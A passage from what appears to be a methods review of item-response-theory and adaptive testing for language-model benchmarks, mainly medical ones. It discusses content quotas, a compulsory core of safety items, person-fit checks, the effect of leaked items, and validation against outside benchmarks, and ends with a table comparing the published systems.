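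Quotas keep the weights on different abilities nearly the same for every model, although the score still combines several abilities. They also limit the effect of a biased calibration that gives high discriminations to one kind of item. But the quota categories have to match the abilities on which models differ. A cardiology quota won't help if some cardiology items test recall, others test calculation, and the computer always picks the recall items.

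Items about patient safety need a stronger guarantee of being included, because an adaptive test will rarely choose the easy ones for a strong model. An item with a difficulty of −3 and a discrimination of 1 provides only 0.007 units of information about a model of ability 2, compared with 0.25 for an item matched to the model's ability. If the easy item appears and the model misses it, the score falls by no more than it would for missing an obscure item with the same discrimination. The compulsory core that Zheng and colleagues propose would ensure that every model answers such safety items.

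Results on such a core should be reported separately from the ability score. The core also has to be fairly large. A model that passes all 60 safety items could still fail up to about 5% of similar items, at 95% confidence. With only ten items, it could fail up to about 26%.

### Unusual answer patterns

Some models fail items that are easy for their ability and pass harder ones, and a single score describes them badly. A person-fit statistic finds them by comparing the probability of a model's answers with what the formula would expect at that ability. Luo and colleagues used one called Zh:

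Zh = (observed log likelihood − expected log likelihood) / standard deviation of the log likelihood

Luo and colleagues flagged values below −1.96, which about 2.5% of normal test-takers should reach by chance. Flagged results appeared at all levels of ability but were most common among weak models. Weak models with three or more right answers on very hard items mostly fell below the cutoff, which they attribute to sensitivity to question format.

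Guessing is a simpler explanation for some of these cases. MedIRT uses the 2PL, which has no guessing floor. For a language model with ability −1.5 and an item with discrimination 1.5 and difficulty 2, the 2PL gives a 0.5% chance of a right answer. Blind guessing among four options gives 25%, so a model that guessed on 12 such items would get three right on average.

Luo and colleagues also sorted the items into five tiers of difficulty and looked for models that did better on a harder tier. A small coding model got 9.6% of the easy items right and 13.7% of the medium ones. If each tier holds about a fifth of the 1,100 items, that difference is about 1.3 standard errors and could be chance. Codex Mini's rise from 88.5% on the easiest tier to 98.1% on the next is too large to be chance. But more than 20 models, many of them strong, had the same kind of reversal, so the easiest tier may contain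 some faulty items.

Adaptive tests are poorly suited to checking for unusual answer patterns. If a model has exactly an even chance of getting each item right, every pattern is equally likely and none can look unusual. Builders should therefore run this check on pilot answers to the whole bank. In live tests, the compulsory easy items can help. When a model's pattern is unusual, the report should show its results by topic and difficulty, and someone should check for leaked items or misread answers before relying on the score.

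### Why agreement with the full bank is not enough

The main evidence in most published tests is a close match between the short score and the full-bank score. This comparison can expose problems in how items are selected, but not a flaw that both scores share.

Suppose models' true knowledge has a standard deviation of 0.7. Leaked questions are spread evenly through the bank, so they add the same error to a model's short-test and full-bank scores, with a standard deviation of 0.3 across models. The short test has a further error with a standard deviation of 0.15. The short-test score would then correlate at 0.98 with the full-bank score but at only 0.90 with true knowledge. A longer short test would raise the first correlation towards 1 but the second only to about 0.92.

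A rule that marks a right answer wrong if the model adds an explanation has a similar effect. The full-bank percentage correct is a slightly better standard than the full-bank ability score because it doesn't use the estimated item properties, but leaked items and wrong answer keys can still distort it.

### Agreement with evidence outside the bank

The last check is to compare the scores with results that don't depend on the bank, preferably from a different kind of task. Luo and colleagues compared MedIRT's rankings with ten outside benchmarks, including doctors' preferences and safety judgments. The rankings were related to six of them at a statistically significant level. On four of the six, MedIRT's ability scores matched the outside ranking better than percentage correct did, and on the other two the two did equally well.

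This is weak evidence that ability scores work better than percentages. The comparisons had between 6 and 36 models, the typical improvement in rank correlation was 0.026, and none of the differences was significant on its own. If the two methods were equally good and the comparisons were independent, one or the other would still win all four one time in eight.

This check has no standard threshold, because the correlation depends on how widely the models vary. A useful rule is that, among models of similar strength, the adaptive score should predict the outside results at least as well as the percentage correct on the same number of randomly chosen items. If it doesn't, the ability scale has added nothing for that purpose, and the builder should return to the earlier checks to find out why.

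### What the published systems report

Each of the four main systems has published results for some of these checks, but none has a published test of individual items for DIF. MedIRT isn't adaptive, so it avoids capitalization on chance in choosing items for each model. A dash means the main paper gives no result for the check.

| Check | Chinese trial | MedIRT | ATLAS | Fluid Benchmarking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
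| Faulty items | — | Removed items with loadings of 0.30 or less | Removed items with correlations below 0.1 | Counted mislabeled items per test |
| Difficulty range | Gives the range, −1.11 to 1.44 | Results by difficulty tier | Removed items that over 95% of models got right | Warns about items no model solved |
| Dimensionality | Students only | One-factor screen within each topic | Fit of one ability only | Tried several abilities |
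| Local dependence | Students only | — | Q3 on models' answers | Assumed independence |
| DIF | — | — | No item test, but held out one model family | — |
| Item fit | — | — | Average fit of each bank | — |
| Stability across samples | — | Predicted held-out models' answers | Tested later models on one benchmark | — |
| Protection against overestimated discriminations | — | Not adaptive | Random choice among the top five items | Priors on item properties |
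| Content quotas | — | 100 items per topic before screening | Recommended, not used | — |
| Unusual answer patterns | — | Zh and difficulty tiers | — | — |
| Outside evidence | 141 open-ended questions | Ten outside benchmarks | Related MMLU subjects | Rank on a second benchmark |
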